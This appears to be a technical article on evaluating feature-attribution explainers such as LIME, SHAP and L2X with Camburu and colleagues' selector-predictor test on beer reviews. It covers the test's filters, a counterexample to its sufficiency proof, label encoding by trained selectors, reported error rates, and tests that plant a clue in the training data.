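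The filter also discards some harmless reviews. Suppose the selector picks "a gorgeous" from the full review but only "gorgeous" in the second run. The rating may be almost the same, but Camburu and colleagues discard such reviews because they are hard to tell apart from real handshakes. Camburu later suggested comparing m(S) with m(x) and allowing a small tolerance. This would keep more reviews, since she noticed that the two predictions were often very close even when the selections differed. The strict version seems a sensible default if there are plenty of reviews, because an undetected handshake could make the test penalise a correct explanation, which is worse than having a smaller test.

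Camburu and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the unselected words in the remaining reviews have "zero contribution" to the prediction. They proved only that removing all of these words together leaves the prediction unchanged, which could also happen if their effects cancelled out. In her thesis, Camburu instead assumes that words outside the sufficient subset are irrelevant. The test therefore suits explainers that look for minimal sufficient subsets, but may be unfair to a Shapley explainer that gives credit to a redundant word.

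In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) build a similar check into training. Their network outputs a prediction and a score for each feature, and the features that score above a threshold form S. The network then runs again with the features in S intact and the others replaced. Training adds one penalty for disagreement between the two predictions and another that grows with the size of S.

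The unselected features are replaced with a fixed baseline, values sampled from a distribution, or values that an attack algorithm has chosen to change the prediction. The strongest evidence that the selected features are sufficient is a prediction that stays the same under attack. However, a training penalty only makes sufficient selections more likely, so anyone testing explainers on such a network would still have to check that the selection is sufficient for each input.

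### Second filter: finding words that clearly matter

The selected words can't all serve as the words that an explainer should rank highly, because some may be there only to join up a phrase. Camburu and colleagues therefore look for selected words whose removal changes the prediction by at least a threshold τ:

R = { w ∈ S : |pred(S without w) − m(x)| ≥ τ }

Camburu and colleagues call these words independently relevant. The second filter keeps a review only if it contains at least one of them. When a word is removed, only the predictor runs again, so any change in the prediction comes from the missing word and not from a new selection. For the beer reviews, Camburu and colleagues chose τ = 0.1 because the true ratings go from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

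The filter takes little computation. If S has ten words, it needs ten runs of the predictor, whereas checking whether S is minimal could mean trying up to 1,024 subsets. The filter also has to be run only once, since the same reviews can be used for any number of explainers. The reviews are valid only for that trained model, though. Camburu notes that training the same architecture again from a different starting point may produce a different set of reviews.

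Here is an invented review of eight words: "Pours dark, feels wonderfully smooth and creamy throughout." Suppose the model predicts a rating of 0.9 for how the beer feels in the mouth. It selects "wonderfully smooth and creamy", and selects all four words again when given only those. Removing them one at a time gives these results:

| Word removed | Prediction | Change | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
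| wonderfully | 0.75 | 0.15 | Independently relevant |
| smooth | 0.60 | 0.30 | Independently relevant |
| and | 0.90 | 0 | Undetermined |
| creamy | 0.85 | 0.05 | Undetermined |

The other four words, "Pours", "dark", "feels" and "throughout", are unselected.

"Undetermined" means that the model selected the word but the second filter couldn't establish whether it mattered. The word "and" is probably filler. "Creamy" may be important despite the small change, because "smooth" could give the model the same information. If removing both words lowered the prediction to 0.3, the drop of 0.6 would be much larger than the 0.35 expected from adding the separate changes.

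The test compares only unselected words with independently relevant ones, so it never penalises an explainer for where it ranks undetermined words. Ranking "and" below "dark" is not a mistake if "and" has no effect, and ranking "creamy" above "smooth" may be correct if "creamy" is important.

### Three ways to count errors

Let D be the set of remaining reviews, and let r₁(x), r₂(x) and so on be the words of review x, ranked by the explainer from most to least important. If the explainer gives signed scores, it makes sense to rank words by absolute value, since the second filter counts changes in either direction. In the formulas, a condition in square brackets equals 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't.

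**First-word errors** are the share of reviews in which the top-ranked word is unselected:

(1/|D|) Σₓ [ r₁(x) ∈ N ]

**Misranked reviews** are the share in which at least one unselected word is above an independently relevant one:

(1/|D|) Σₓ [ rᵢ(x) ∈ N and rⱼ(x) ∈ R for some i < j ]

**Misranked words** are the average number of unselected words above the lowest-ranked independently relevant word, whose rank is L(x):

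(1/|D|) Σₓ Σ_{i < L(x)} [ rᵢ(x) ∈ N ]

Suppose two explainers rank the words of the invented review as follows:

| Rank | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | smooth | feels (unselected) |
| 2 | and | smooth |
| 3 | dark (unselected) | creamy |
| 4 | wonderfully | dark (unselected) |
| 5 | creamy | Pours (unselected) |
| 6 | feels (unselected) | wonderfully |
| 7 | Pours (unselected) | and |
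| 8 | throughout (unselected) | throughout (unselected) |

Explainer A's top word is "smooth", which the model selected, so there is no first-word error. The lowest-ranked independently relevant word is "wonderfully", in fourth place. The only unselected word above it is "dark", so the review counts as misranked, with one misranked word. Ranking "and" second is not an error, because the model selected it.

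Explainer B makes a first-word error by ranking "feels" first. It also misranks the review, because it places three unselected words ("feels", "dark" and "Pours") above "wonderfully", which is sixth. The three results for this review are 0, 1 and 1 for explainer A and 1, 1 and 3 for explainer B. The test averages these results over all the remaining reviews.

An explainer that ranked these eight words at random would make a first-word error half the time, since four of the eight are unselected. It would misrank the review with probability 14/15, because one in 15 orderings of the six words that count has both independently relevant words on top. It would misrank 2⅔ words on average, so Explainer B does slightly worse than chance on the third measure.

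A review with a first-word error is always misranked too, because every remaining review has an independently relevant word that should have ranked higher. The number of misranked words depends heavily on the independently relevant word that the explainer ranks lowest. If explainer A ranked "wonderfully" last, its count would rise from one to four, even though "smooth" would still be first. In a long review, one such word can add dozens to the count, so a few reviews may dominate the average.

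An explainer can get a perfect score without ranking the selected words in a sensible order. Ambsdorf points out that the test doesn't check how much importance an explainer gives to one contributing feature relative to another, and that it works only with selector-predictor models. Camburu says the measures can be adapted for explainers that return a subset instead of a ranking. One could, for example, count an error when the subset contains an unselected word but leaves out an independently relevant one.

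The explainer should be applied to the whole model, not just the predictor. For example, if LIME deletes words from a review, the selector has to choose again from the remaining words.

### Using image regions instead of words

Camburu and colleagues suggest an image version that uses super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The selector would pick some patches, and the predictor would classify the image with the others blurred. The first filter would run the partly blurred image through the whole model and check that it selects the same patches. The second would blur the selected patches one at a time and measure how much the probability of the predicted class changes. Class probabilities have no natural step like the 0.1 between beer ratings, so the choice of τ would be more arbitrary.

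Blurring causes two problems. A blurred patch still shows its average colour, so the predictor receives some information directly from the unselected patches. In the second run, the model would blur those patches again, so the predictor's input would change slightly and the proof of sufficiency would no longer hold exactly. Filling the unselected patches with uniform grey would solve both problems.

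Another solution is to withhold the unselected patches from the predictor altogether. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, do this with a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and passes information between them through attention. They note that many earlier models hid the background too late, after the network had already mixed information from the whole image into every patch, or only reduced its weight. In their model, the first stage reads the full image and selects patches. In the second, the attention between patches i and j is

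softmax( QKᵀ/√D + M ), with Mᵢⱼ = −∞ if either patch is unselected and 0 otherwise

Here QKᵀ/√D contains the usual attention scores. Adding −∞ to an unselected patch's score makes its weight exactly zero, so the second stage receives nothing from that patch. Instead of using REINFORCE, training applies the all-or-nothing selection when computing the prediction but computes the gradient as if the selection had been gradual.

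This blocks the direct route but not the handshake, because the first stage still sees the whole image. Aniraj and colleagues acknowledge that selectors in earlier models could encode the class in the pattern of selected regions. They add training terms that push the selector towards coherent parts of objects, which may make such encoding less likely but doesn't rule it out. Testing explainers with this model would therefore still require the first filter, with the unselected patches hidden from both stages in the second run.

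The second filter would be easy to add because the first stage can divide the selected region into several parts, such as a bird's head and wings, and users can already drop a part before the second stage runs. Dropping one part at a time would show which ones are independently relevant. For explainers that score pixels, the scores would then have to be combined into one score for each part. Adding them up would favour large parts, while averaging them could favour small ones, so the choice of method might affect which explainers pass.

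## Where the selector-predictor guarantee fails

The first filter proves that the selected words are sufficient for the rating. It doesn't prove the stronger claim by Camburu and colleagues (2019) that each unselected word has "zero contribution", because a prediction can depend on each of several words even if removing all of them together leaves it unchanged. From that claim, they inferred that every unselected word must rank below every independently relevant one, and that their measures penalise an explainer only when it has certainly made an error.

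### A counterexample

Suppose a selector picks "good" if a review contains "good" together with both "not" and "very", or with neither of them. Otherwise it picks nothing. The predictor returns 0.8 for "good" and 0 for nothing. This is a strange way to judge sentiment, since "very good" gets 0, but a guarantee has to hold for strange models too. For the review "Not very good", the model behaves as follows:

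| Words kept | Selector picks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | good | 0.8 |
| very, good | nothing | 0 |
| not, good | nothing | 0 |
| good | good | 0.8 |
| any set without "good" | nothing | 0 |

The review passes both filters. Given "good" alone, the selector picks "good" again, and removing "good" from the predictor's input lowers the score by 0.8, above the threshold of 0.1. The test therefore treats "not" and "very" as irrelevant. Yet deleting either word alone lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.

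The Shapley values are 0.53 for "good" and 0.13 each for "not" and "very". "Not" adds 0.8 in the two orders where it comes last, subtracts 0.8 in the order "good", "not", "very", and has no effect in the other three, so its average effect is 0.8/6. A Shapley explainer would still rank "good" first and avoid a penalty. An explainer that scores each word by the effect of deleting it would give all three words 0.8. If it listed "not" first, the test would count a first-word error.

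### The mistake in the proof

The 2019 proof reasons roughly as follows:

1. If an unselected word influences the prediction through a handshake, deleting that word changes the prediction.
2. So if deleting the word leaves the prediction unchanged, the word was not part of a handshake.
3. So if deleting all the unselected words leaves the prediction unchanged, none of them was part of a handshake.

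Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. Step 2 is about deleting one word, so applying it to every unselected word would require deleting each of them separately. The filter only shows what happens when they are all deleted together. In "Not very good", deleting both unselected words doesn't change the prediction, but deleting either one alone does.

Step 1 is also too strong. If two unselected words give the selector the same information, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the selector uses that information. Deleting the words one at a time would therefore not fully repair the proof. The rest of the argument, which derives equal predictions from equal selections, is sound.

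In her 2020 thesis, Camburu treats it as an assumption that the unselected words are irrelevant and that the words classed as independently relevant are in fact relevant. She warns that the first assumption can fail when unselected words cancel each other out, and the second when removing a word changes how the model processes the rest. She also describes several cases where the test may penalise an explainer unfairly, and proposes three further checks for future work.

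### Unselected words that are redundant

A selector-predictor model that follows the four film-review rules would probably select "very" and "good" from "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." But "nice" has a higher Shapley value than "very", so the test would count the review as misranked even when its words are ranked correctly by Shapley value.

The problem gets worse if the rules change slightly, so that the model returns 0.9 for "very good", otherwise 0.8 for "nice", and otherwise 0. The Shapley values are then 0.53 for "nice" and 0.18 each for "very" and "good", so an explainer that calculated them perfectly would make a first-word error.

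Camburu proposes running the model on the unselected words alone and comparing the result with its prediction for an empty input. If the two differ, the model can use something in the unselected words, and the review should be discarded. Here, the unselected words contain "nice" and score 0.8 instead of 0, so the check correctly discards the review.

The guarantee fails if the redundant word affects the score only in combination with a selected one. In Camburu's example, "The beer tastes nice, very good.", the model uses words of praise only if "tastes" is also present. The selector picks "tastes", "very" and "good". Without "tastes", the remaining words, "The beer nice", give the default score, so the check misses "nice".

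Redundancy may be common in beer reviews. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues used short passages about a beer's appearance and allowed the model of Lei and colleagues to select eight words on average. The model classified the passages as positive or negative with 81.4% accuracy. A separate network trained on the leftover words reached 74.6%, where guessing would give about 50%. Two human evaluators who saw only the leftover words got 63.5% right. The leftover words therefore contained information about the label, though this doesn't prove that the original model would have used them.

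### More than one sufficient subset

The unfair penalties above affect Shapley explainers, for which the test wasn't designed. The test can also unfairly penalise explainers that look for minimal sufficient subsets. In "Tastes good, refreshing.", "Tastes" together with either "good" or "refreshing" gives a taste score of 0.6. If the selector picks "Tastes" and "good", an explainer that ranks "Tastes" first and "refreshing" second has found a correct minimal sufficient subset, but the test penalises it for ranking the unselected "refreshing" above "good".

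The second filter contributes to this because it doesn't rerun the selector. When the filter removes "good", the predictor receives only "Tastes" and returns 0, so "good" counts as independently relevant. But if someone deleted "good" from the review itself, the selector could pick "refreshing" instead and the score would stay at 0.6.

Camburu suggests detecting other sufficient subsets by checking whether the unselected words alone give the same prediction as the full review. This check can find only subsets that don't overlap with the selection. In the example, the only unselected word is "refreshing", which gives a taste score of 0 without "Tastes", so the check misses the alternative. It also adds little to the check for redundant words, because any review it flags would fail that check too, unless the full review happened to receive the default score. Camburu says it is unclear how often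 a second sufficient subset occurs in practice.

### Words that matter only because of a deletion

The model that scores only a beer's smell assigns each word of praise or criticism to the nearest aspect. Suppose that, given "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell, brown bottle.", it selects the first four words and returns −0.3 because of "peculiar". When the second filter removes "Tastes", smell becomes the nearest aspect to "horrible", and the score drops to −1. The test therefore counts "Tastes" as independently relevant, although the beer's taste played no part in the original score. It would penalise an explainer for ranking "brown" above "Tastes", even though neither word mattered.

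Camburu worries most about reviews that contain both such a word and unselected words that affect the score but cancel each other out. The test would then penalize an explainer for ranking words with a real influence above one whose influence came from the deletion. She expects this to be rare, because the selector would have to pick the misleading word and leave out the cancelling ones.

To find the cancelling words, Camburu's third check deletes each unselected word on its own and discards the review if the prediction changes. This would catch "Not very good" but miss a model in which either "amazing" or "awesome" is enough to cancel either "horrible" or "awful". If a review contains all four, deleting any one of them changes nothing. Deleting pairs would reveal the cancellation, but a review with 130 unselected words has 8,385 pairs, and some cancellations only show up when larger groups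 are deleted. She leaves open whether all such groups can be ruled out without an exponential number of runs.

The check also ignores the selected words, so the review with the brown bottle would pass. And it may discard harmless reviews, because deleting an unselected word can also change how the model processes the remaining words.

Another limitation is that the filters and checks only delete words and never replace them. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) argue in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* that the context of "good" matters even when it contains no "not", because the context is needed to establish that "not" is absent. Replacing "was" with "wasn't" in "The movie was good" might change the score even if deleting "was" does not.

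The same applies to Jethani and colleagues' troponin example. If a model treats a missing blood test as normal, deleting a normal result won't change its prediction, but an abnormal result could have led the model to use a different scan. Bassan and colleagues train their networks against replacements chosen by an attack, which comes closer to testing for this kind of influence.

### Do trained selectors hide information?

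The counterexample is invented, so it doesn't show how often trained selectors behave this way, but there is good evidence that they can learn codes.

Yu and colleagues use the term "degenerate selection" for cases where the selector encodes the label in its choice of trivial features. For example, it could pick the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor could then classify every text correctly, even though the selected words would not explain the label.

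Yu and colleagues found the clearest signs of this in a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses both the text and that label to choose words. The model's accuracy was 87.0%, and a network trained on the unselected words reached 85.8%. Removing words at random left less information behind, and accuracy from the remaining words was 83.1%. When they also trained the selector to leave out as little useful information as possible, accuracy from the unselected words fell to 73.6%, while the model still reached 85.3%.

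In another experiment, Lei and colleagues' model tended to select colours such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector used some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one.

A degenerate selection poorly explains why a review deserves its label, but it doesn't necessarily invalidate the test. Suppose a selector picks the full stop if a review contains a positive word and the comma otherwise. The predictor returns 0.9 for a full stop, 0.1 for a comma and 0.5 for an empty selection.

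For "Dark, lovely beer.", the selector picks the full stop. Given the full stop alone, it has no positive word and no comma to pick, so it returns nothing and the filter discards the review. "Flat, stale beer." passes because the comma alone leads to the same selection. The comma is the only feature that matters in this review, and deleting "stale" has no effect. An explainer that ranks "stale" first is therefore correctly penalized, even if that choice looks sensible.

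Selectors may also settle on poor words without using a code, a failure called interlocking. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), also by Yu and colleagues, explains that the predictor trains only on what the selector picks. If the selector starts with an uninformative sentence, the predictor learns to use that sentence and does badly on better ones, which gives the selector a reason not to switch. In the paper's example, the loss is 1 if both modules use the better sentence, 2 if both use the worse one, and 10 or 20 if they disagree, so once both use the worse sentence, neither can lower the loss by changing alone.

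To provoke this failure, the researchers trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review for 20 rounds before training both modules together. The task was to predict the rating for how the beer feels in the mouth, but the first sentence is usually about its appearance. The selector then chose the first sentence in every test review, and the model was still 75.6% accurate. Annotators had marked relevant text in the first sentence of only 0.2% of the reviews.

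Always selecting the first sentence would be a serious fault in a model meant to justify its ratings, but it is harmless for testing explainers because the choice can't carry any information about the other sentences. An explainer should report that the model relied on the first sentence, even though a person would look elsewhere. The paper nevertheless repeats the general claim that unselected input is guaranteed to contribute nothing, which the counterexample disproves.

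Jethani and colleagues measure how much of a model's accuracy comes from the selector encoding the prediction in its choice of features. They use EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on random subsets of the input. L2X's own predictor could classify MNIST digits from single selected pixels, but EVAL-X reached only 11.4% accuracy on the same pixels, close to guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays with two possible labels, accuracy fell from 75.0% with L2X's predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X.

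They also ran tests on established artificial datasets in which one feature, like troponin, determines which of the others affect the label. L2X selected this deciding feature for only 24% to 62% of inputs, depending on the dataset. Their own method, REAL-X, selected it every time. REAL-X trains the predictor on random subsets of the features from the start, and trains the selector to work with that predictor.

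A model trained this way would probably be a better basis for testing explainers, but it wouldn't rule out the counterexample. The predictor in the counterexample behaves normally, giving "good" a high score and returning a default for an empty selection. The information about "not" and "very" enters through the selector's decision whether to pick "good".

A good EVAL-X result doesn't prove that there is no encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations built from words statistically associated with a model's predicted label, using no other information from the model. On film reviews, ten such words gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, high enough for the encoding to escape detection.

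*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding in general terms, using conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes if knowing which words were selected gives information about the label beyond what the words themselves give. In the earlier handshake, the word "very" could come before "good" or "bad", but the selector picks it only before "good". Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations generated by a large language model.

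These results make hidden influence a realistic concern, but they describe whole datasets. The size of the gap between a model's own accuracy and its EVAL-X accuracy doesn't show whether any particular input is affected. The filters of Camburu and colleagues are more useful here because they check each review separately.

Zheng and colleagues, in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021), conclude that it is unclear what kind of interpretability these models provide, and call for stricter evaluation. Researchers have since tried many changes to the training to prevent the failure. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several, including using one text encoder for both modules and reducing the information that selected and unselected words share.

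*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* reports that sharing an encoder brought the largest improvement, but that the origin of degenerate selection is still poorly understood. It also cites Zheng and colleagues' argument that some proposed remedies can't rule out degenerate selection. Researchers who use an improved model to test explainers would therefore still have to check each input.

### Which penalties are justified

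Whether an explainer deserves a penalty for ranking an unselected word above an independently relevant one depends on what its ranking is supposed to measure:

| What the ranking measures | When the penalty is justified |
|---|---|
| The effect of deleting each word on its own | Deleting the unselected word from the full review has a smaller effect than deleting the independently relevant one |
| Which words form a minimal sufficient subset | The independently relevant word belongs to the subset the model used, and the unselected word belongs to no other genuine one |
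| Shapley values | The unselected word has a smaller average effect over all orders |

For single deletions, we can settle this for any two words by running the whole model twice more, each time with a different one of them deleted from the review.

For minimal sufficient subsets, most of the remaining doubt comes from alternative sufficient subsets. One could run the model on only the explainer's highest-ranked words and withdraw the penalty if the prediction stayed the same, but this would be too lenient. Some subsets are sufficient only because deleting the other words changes what the remaining words describe, as with the two uses of "amazing" in the review about taste and smell. Camburu considers it a strength of her test that it can penalise explainers for returning such subsets.

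The filters provide much weaker support for Shapley values because they examine only a few of the possible subsets. Camburu's extra checks would remove some of the unfair cases. For a disputed pair of words, one could also estimate both Shapley values by adding words in many random orders. Without such checks, even a ranking counted as a first-word error may be the correct Shapley ranking, as the example with "nice" shows. Camburu therefore recommends using the current test and its results only when the aim is to find the words that were sufficient for a prediction.

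## Error rates of LIME, SHAP and L2X on beer reviews

Camburu and colleagues ran the test on LIME, Kernel SHAP and L2X in 2019, and theirs appears to be the only full run so far. The target models were recurrent networks, so the results may not hold for newer architectures such as transformers. Camburu's thesis gives the same error rates and describes the set-up in more detail.

### From 100,000 reviews to three tests

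The reviews come from BeerAdvocate, a website where users review beers and rate their appearance, aroma and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth) separately. Camburu started from a set of about 100,000 reviews and trained three models, one for each aspect. She used Lei and colleagues' published code with its default settings, then applied the two filters with τ = 0.1.

| | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
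|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded by the first filter | 15.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% |
| Discarded by the second filter, out of the rest | 73.2% | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| Share of reviews kept | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Number of reviews kept | 20,508 | 7,621 | 16,494 |
| Average words per review | 145 | 139 | 153 |
| Selected words | 16.9 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Independently relevant words | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| Unselected words | 121 | 123 | 137 |

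For appearance, 84.1% of reviews passed the first filter and 26.8% of those passed the second, so about 23% of reviews were kept (0.841 × 0.268).

The aroma column has a discrepancy. Dividing the number of reviews kept by the share kept gives about 91,000 starting reviews for appearance, 81,000 for palate and 65,000 for aroma. Camburu says the training set for appearance had 10,000 more reviews than those for palate and aroma, which fits the first two figures but not the third. If aroma also started with about 81,000 reviews, only 9% were kept, and at least one of the rejection rates for aroma is wrong.

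The surviving reviews are typical in some ways. They are about as long as the average BeerAdvocate review, which Lei and colleagues put at 145 words. The models selected 12%, 8% and 6% of the words for the three aspects, close to the 14%, 7% and 7% that Lei and colleagues report for their best model.

The reviews that pass the filters are unusual in how the prediction depends on the words. The second filter removes most reviews in which many words each contribute a little, or in which several words express the same praise. Those reviews are probably harder to explain because no single word stands out, whereas LIME and SHAP should easily spot a word whose deletion has a large effect. LIME and SHAP might therefore have higher error rates on ordinary reviews.

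The first filter discarded far more reviews for aroma than for the other aspects, and Camburu leaves open how many of those were harmless.

### The error rates

Camburu gave LIME and Kernel SHAP 10,000 altered copies of each review and trained L2X for up to 30 passes through the data instead of the default five. She ran each explainer only once, for lack of time. The published table has no baseline, so the random-ranking rows below are estimates based on the average word counts.

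| Aspect | Explainer | First-word errors | Misranked reviews | Misranked words (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | LIME | 4.24% | 24.39% | 7.02 (24.12) |
| | SHAP | 4.74% | 16.81% | 1.16 (7.75) |
| | L2X | 6.58% | 28.85% | 3.54 (12.66) |
| | Random ranking | about 83% | about 99% | at least 60 |
| Aroma | LIME | 14.79% | 32.08% | 12.74 (33.54) |
| | SHAP | 4.24% | 13.53% | 0.83 (7.10) |
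| | L2X | 12.95% | 31.61% | 4.41 (16.25) |
| | Random ranking | about 88% | about 99% | at least 61 |
| Palate | LIME | 2.92% | 13.93% | 3.48 (17.38) |
| | SHAP | 2.65% | 9.20% | 9.25 (9.70), which can't be right |
| | L2X | 12.77% | 29.83% | 3.70 (13.05) |
| | Random ranking | about 90% | about 99% | at least 68 |

A random ranking makes a first-word error whenever its top word is unselected, which happens about 121/145 ≈ 83% of the time for appearance. This figure is approximate, partly because the selected and unselected words add up to five to seven words fewer than the average review length. Dividing by their sum instead would raise the baselines to between 88% and 94%. For the last column, a random ranking puts half of the unselected words, on average, above the independently relevant word if a review has only one, and more if it has several.

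All three explainers do far better than chance, so their rankings contain information about which words the models used. But a random ranking is easy to beat, and the word-list "explainer", which ignores the model, would probably beat it too. Running such a list on the same reviews would provide a more useful baseline, because it would show how much of the explainers' success depends on the model.

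To pass Camburu's test, an explainer must make zero errors on every measure, and none comes close. On aroma, LIME and L2X each ranked an unselected word first in more than one in eight reviews. These rankings count as errors only if the aim is to find sufficient words.

SHAP had the lowest error in seven of the nine comparisons. L2X did better than LIME on all three measures for aroma and on misranked words for appearance, and LIME did better in the other five comparisons. Some of the differences are too small to matter. With 7,621 aroma reviews, the standard error of each misranking rate is about half a percentage point, so 32.08% and 31.61% are effectively equal. Retraining L2X or the target model could also change the results, but we can't tell by how much from a single run.

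LIME tended to misrank fewer reviews than L2X, but more words in each review it misranked. Dividing the average number of misranked words by the share of misranked reviews gives the average for the misranked reviews alone. This is 25 to 40 words for LIME, 12 to 14 for L2X, and 6 to 7 for SHAP on appearance and aroma. LIME's errors may be larger because it limits how many words its linear model can use. If it leaves out a relevant word, that word is tied at zero with most of the review and may end up far down the ranking.

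### SHAP's impossible palate result

According to the table, SHAP misranked an average of 9.25 words per palate review but made errors in only 9.20% of the reviews. The reviews with errors must therefore average about 101 misranked words (9.25 / 0.092), out of about 137 unselected words.

That would be strange, but the standard deviation shows that it is impossible. If p is the share of misranked reviews and μ is the average over all reviews, the counts vary least when every misranked review has the same count, μ/p. The variance is then p(μ/p)² − μ², so the standard deviation must be at least

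μ √((1 − p)/p) = 9.25 × √(0.908/0.092) ≈ 29.1

The table gives 9.70. The other eight entries in that column all satisfy the inequality.

At least one of the three numbers must be wrong. If the average and the standard deviation are right, SHAP misranked at least 48% of the palate reviews, by far the highest rate in the table, which would be odd for the explainer with the lowest rate of first-word errors. If the 9.20% and the standard deviation of 9.70 are right, the average can be at most 3.1. This seems more likely, and correcting a misplaced decimal point would give an average of about 0.93, in line with SHAP's 1.16 and 0.83 on the other aspects. SHAP's average would then be lower than LIME's 3.48, and SHAP would have the lowest error in eight of the nine comparisons.

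The final version of the 2019 paper and the thesis both give the figure as 9.25 and discuss it as a real weakness of SHAP. Camburu's thesis links to a public repository containing the three tests, so a reader could check the figure by rerunning SHAP on the palate reviews.

### Why L2X did worse than SHAP

The test was designed for explainers like L2X, yet SHAP did better everywhere except in the faulty entry.

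Camburu and colleagues suspect that the main reason is L2X's fixed number of words, k. They wanted realistic conditions, in which nobody knows how many words the model relies on, so they set k to the average number that human annotators had highlighted, which was 23 for appearance, 18 for aroma and 13 for palate. The models selected only about 17, 11 and 9 words, so even if L2X found all of them, it would have to add about six, seven and four unselected ones.

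If L2X then put its chosen words in random order, an unselected word would come first in about 27%, 38% and 30% of reviews. Its actual first-word error rates were 7%, 13% and 13%, so it tended to rank the important words higher. But L2X trains its first network to choose words that are informative as a group, which rewards correct ordering only indirectly. The second filter probably increases the mismatch, because it favours reviews in which one or two words have a large effect. Running L2X with several values of k would show how much of its error comes from the choice of k.

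L2X may also have used its selections as a code for the output, as it did with the handwritten digits. If L2X's second network can produce the right output from the selection of a comma, training does not favor selecting a word that the target model used over the comma.

Camburu's other hypothesis is that the models left few redundant words unselected, either because they selected most of them or because the reviews contained few. If so, the unselected words would be irrelevant under both notions of relevance, and the test would be fair to SHAP and LIME as well. This could explain why these methods weren't at a disadvantage, but not why L2X did worse than SHAP. The hypothesis is also doubtful, since Yu and colleagues found that the words a similar model didn't select predicted the beer's rating class well above chance. Camburu left her proposed check for redundant words to future work.

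### The "gorgeous" review

One review from the palate test describes a dark beer with "great mouthfeel and gorgeous lacing". The model selected only the word "gorgeous", and removing it changed the predicted rating by at least 0.1. Lacing is the foam that a beer leaves on the glass, so the model based its rating of mouthfeel on praise for the beer's appearance. It may have learned to do this because ratings of different aspects are correlated, with an average correlation of 63.5% in the full collection, as Lei and colleagues report.

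All three explainers made a first-word error on this review. According to the 2019 paper, LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" as the top two words, and L2X left "gorgeous" out of its top 13. LIME gave "gorgeous" almost no weight, according to the thesis.

The two accounts differ on how people would judge L2X's explanation. The 2019 paper lists L2X's most important words as "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing". It concludes that human judges who assumed the model behaved reasonably would probably have accepted this choice. The thesis instead lists "mouthfeel", "lacing", "and" and a comma. It concludes that the explanation would probably make people trust the model less, even though the model had relied on an informative word.

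The different word lists may explain the opposite conclusions, since "taste" and "great" look like sensible reasons for a palate rating and a comma doesn't. Both conclusions are guesses, because neither work asked people to judge the explanation. Either reaction would be a mistake, because people would be trusting an explainer that had missed the only word the model selected, or blaming the model for the explainer's error.

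### Later use of the test

Camburu presented the test as a ready-made check for other explainers and suggested extending it to other tasks and to images. As of 2026, hardly anyone seems to have done so. No published run appears to use a transformer as the target model, or to test gradient-based explainers such as integrated gradients.

Later papers mostly cite the 2019 paper for its ideas. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) cites it but evaluates explainers differently. Ambsdorf discusses the test as one of six ways to measure faithfulness, then proposes three new measures for explanations written in sentences, which a test based on word rankings doesn't cover.

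In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?* (2023), Carmichael and Scheirer cite the 2019 paper's account of explainers whose scores add up to the prediction. They compared explainers on models whose feature contributions they could calculate exactly, and SHAP again did better than LIME. This only partly supports the beer-review ranking, because their standard of correctness is closer to what SHAP is designed to estimate.

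The most relevant criticism of the kind of model the test depends on comes from *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, which argues that the selected words don't explain a prediction because the selector is itself a black box. This is a strong objection to presenting those words to users as the model's reasons. It weakens the test less, because the test depends only on whether the unselected words affected the rating, not on why the selector chose "gorgeous".

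## Tests that plant a decisive clue in the data

The selector-predictor test starts from a trained model and looks for words the model ignored. Researchers can also start from the data and change it so that an accurate model has to use a feature they chose. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give an example of a fault they want explainers to catch. A cancer centre adds a small timestamp to its X-rays, and most of its patients have cancer, so a network trained on those images may learn to rely on the timestamp.

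In a real dataset, nobody may know about the timestamp. Researchers who add it themselves know which pixels it covers, so they can test explainers in four steps:

1. Change the data so that the timestamp predicts the label and nothing else does.
2. Train a model.
3. Confirm that the model uses the timestamp, either from its accuracy or by removing the timestamp.
4. Measure how much of each explainer's attribution falls on the timestamp.

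### What the model's accuracy proves

If the planted clue is a timestamp on every cancer image but the tumours are still visible, a model can be accurate by using the tumours alone, so an explainer that highlights a tumour may be right. Zhou and colleagues therefore reassign the labels before adding a clue. Each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. They add the clue only to images whose new label is positive. The expected accuracy of a model that ignores the clue is at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger.

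With r = 0.5, the new labels are coin flips, so a model that ignores the clue gets about 50% of new images right, however well it recognises tumours. Suppose a trained model gets 190 of 200 test images right, or 95%. The chance of doing at least that well by guessing is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so the model must be using the clue. We can also estimate how often. If the clue settles a share q of the predictions and the model guesses the rest, then

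q + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.95

and q = 0.9. The clue settles at least 90% of the predictions, and more if the model sometimes misreads it. With r = 0.9, the same accuracy would give only q = 0.5, because the original features could already produce an accuracy of 90%. With r = 1, no accuracy would prove anything.

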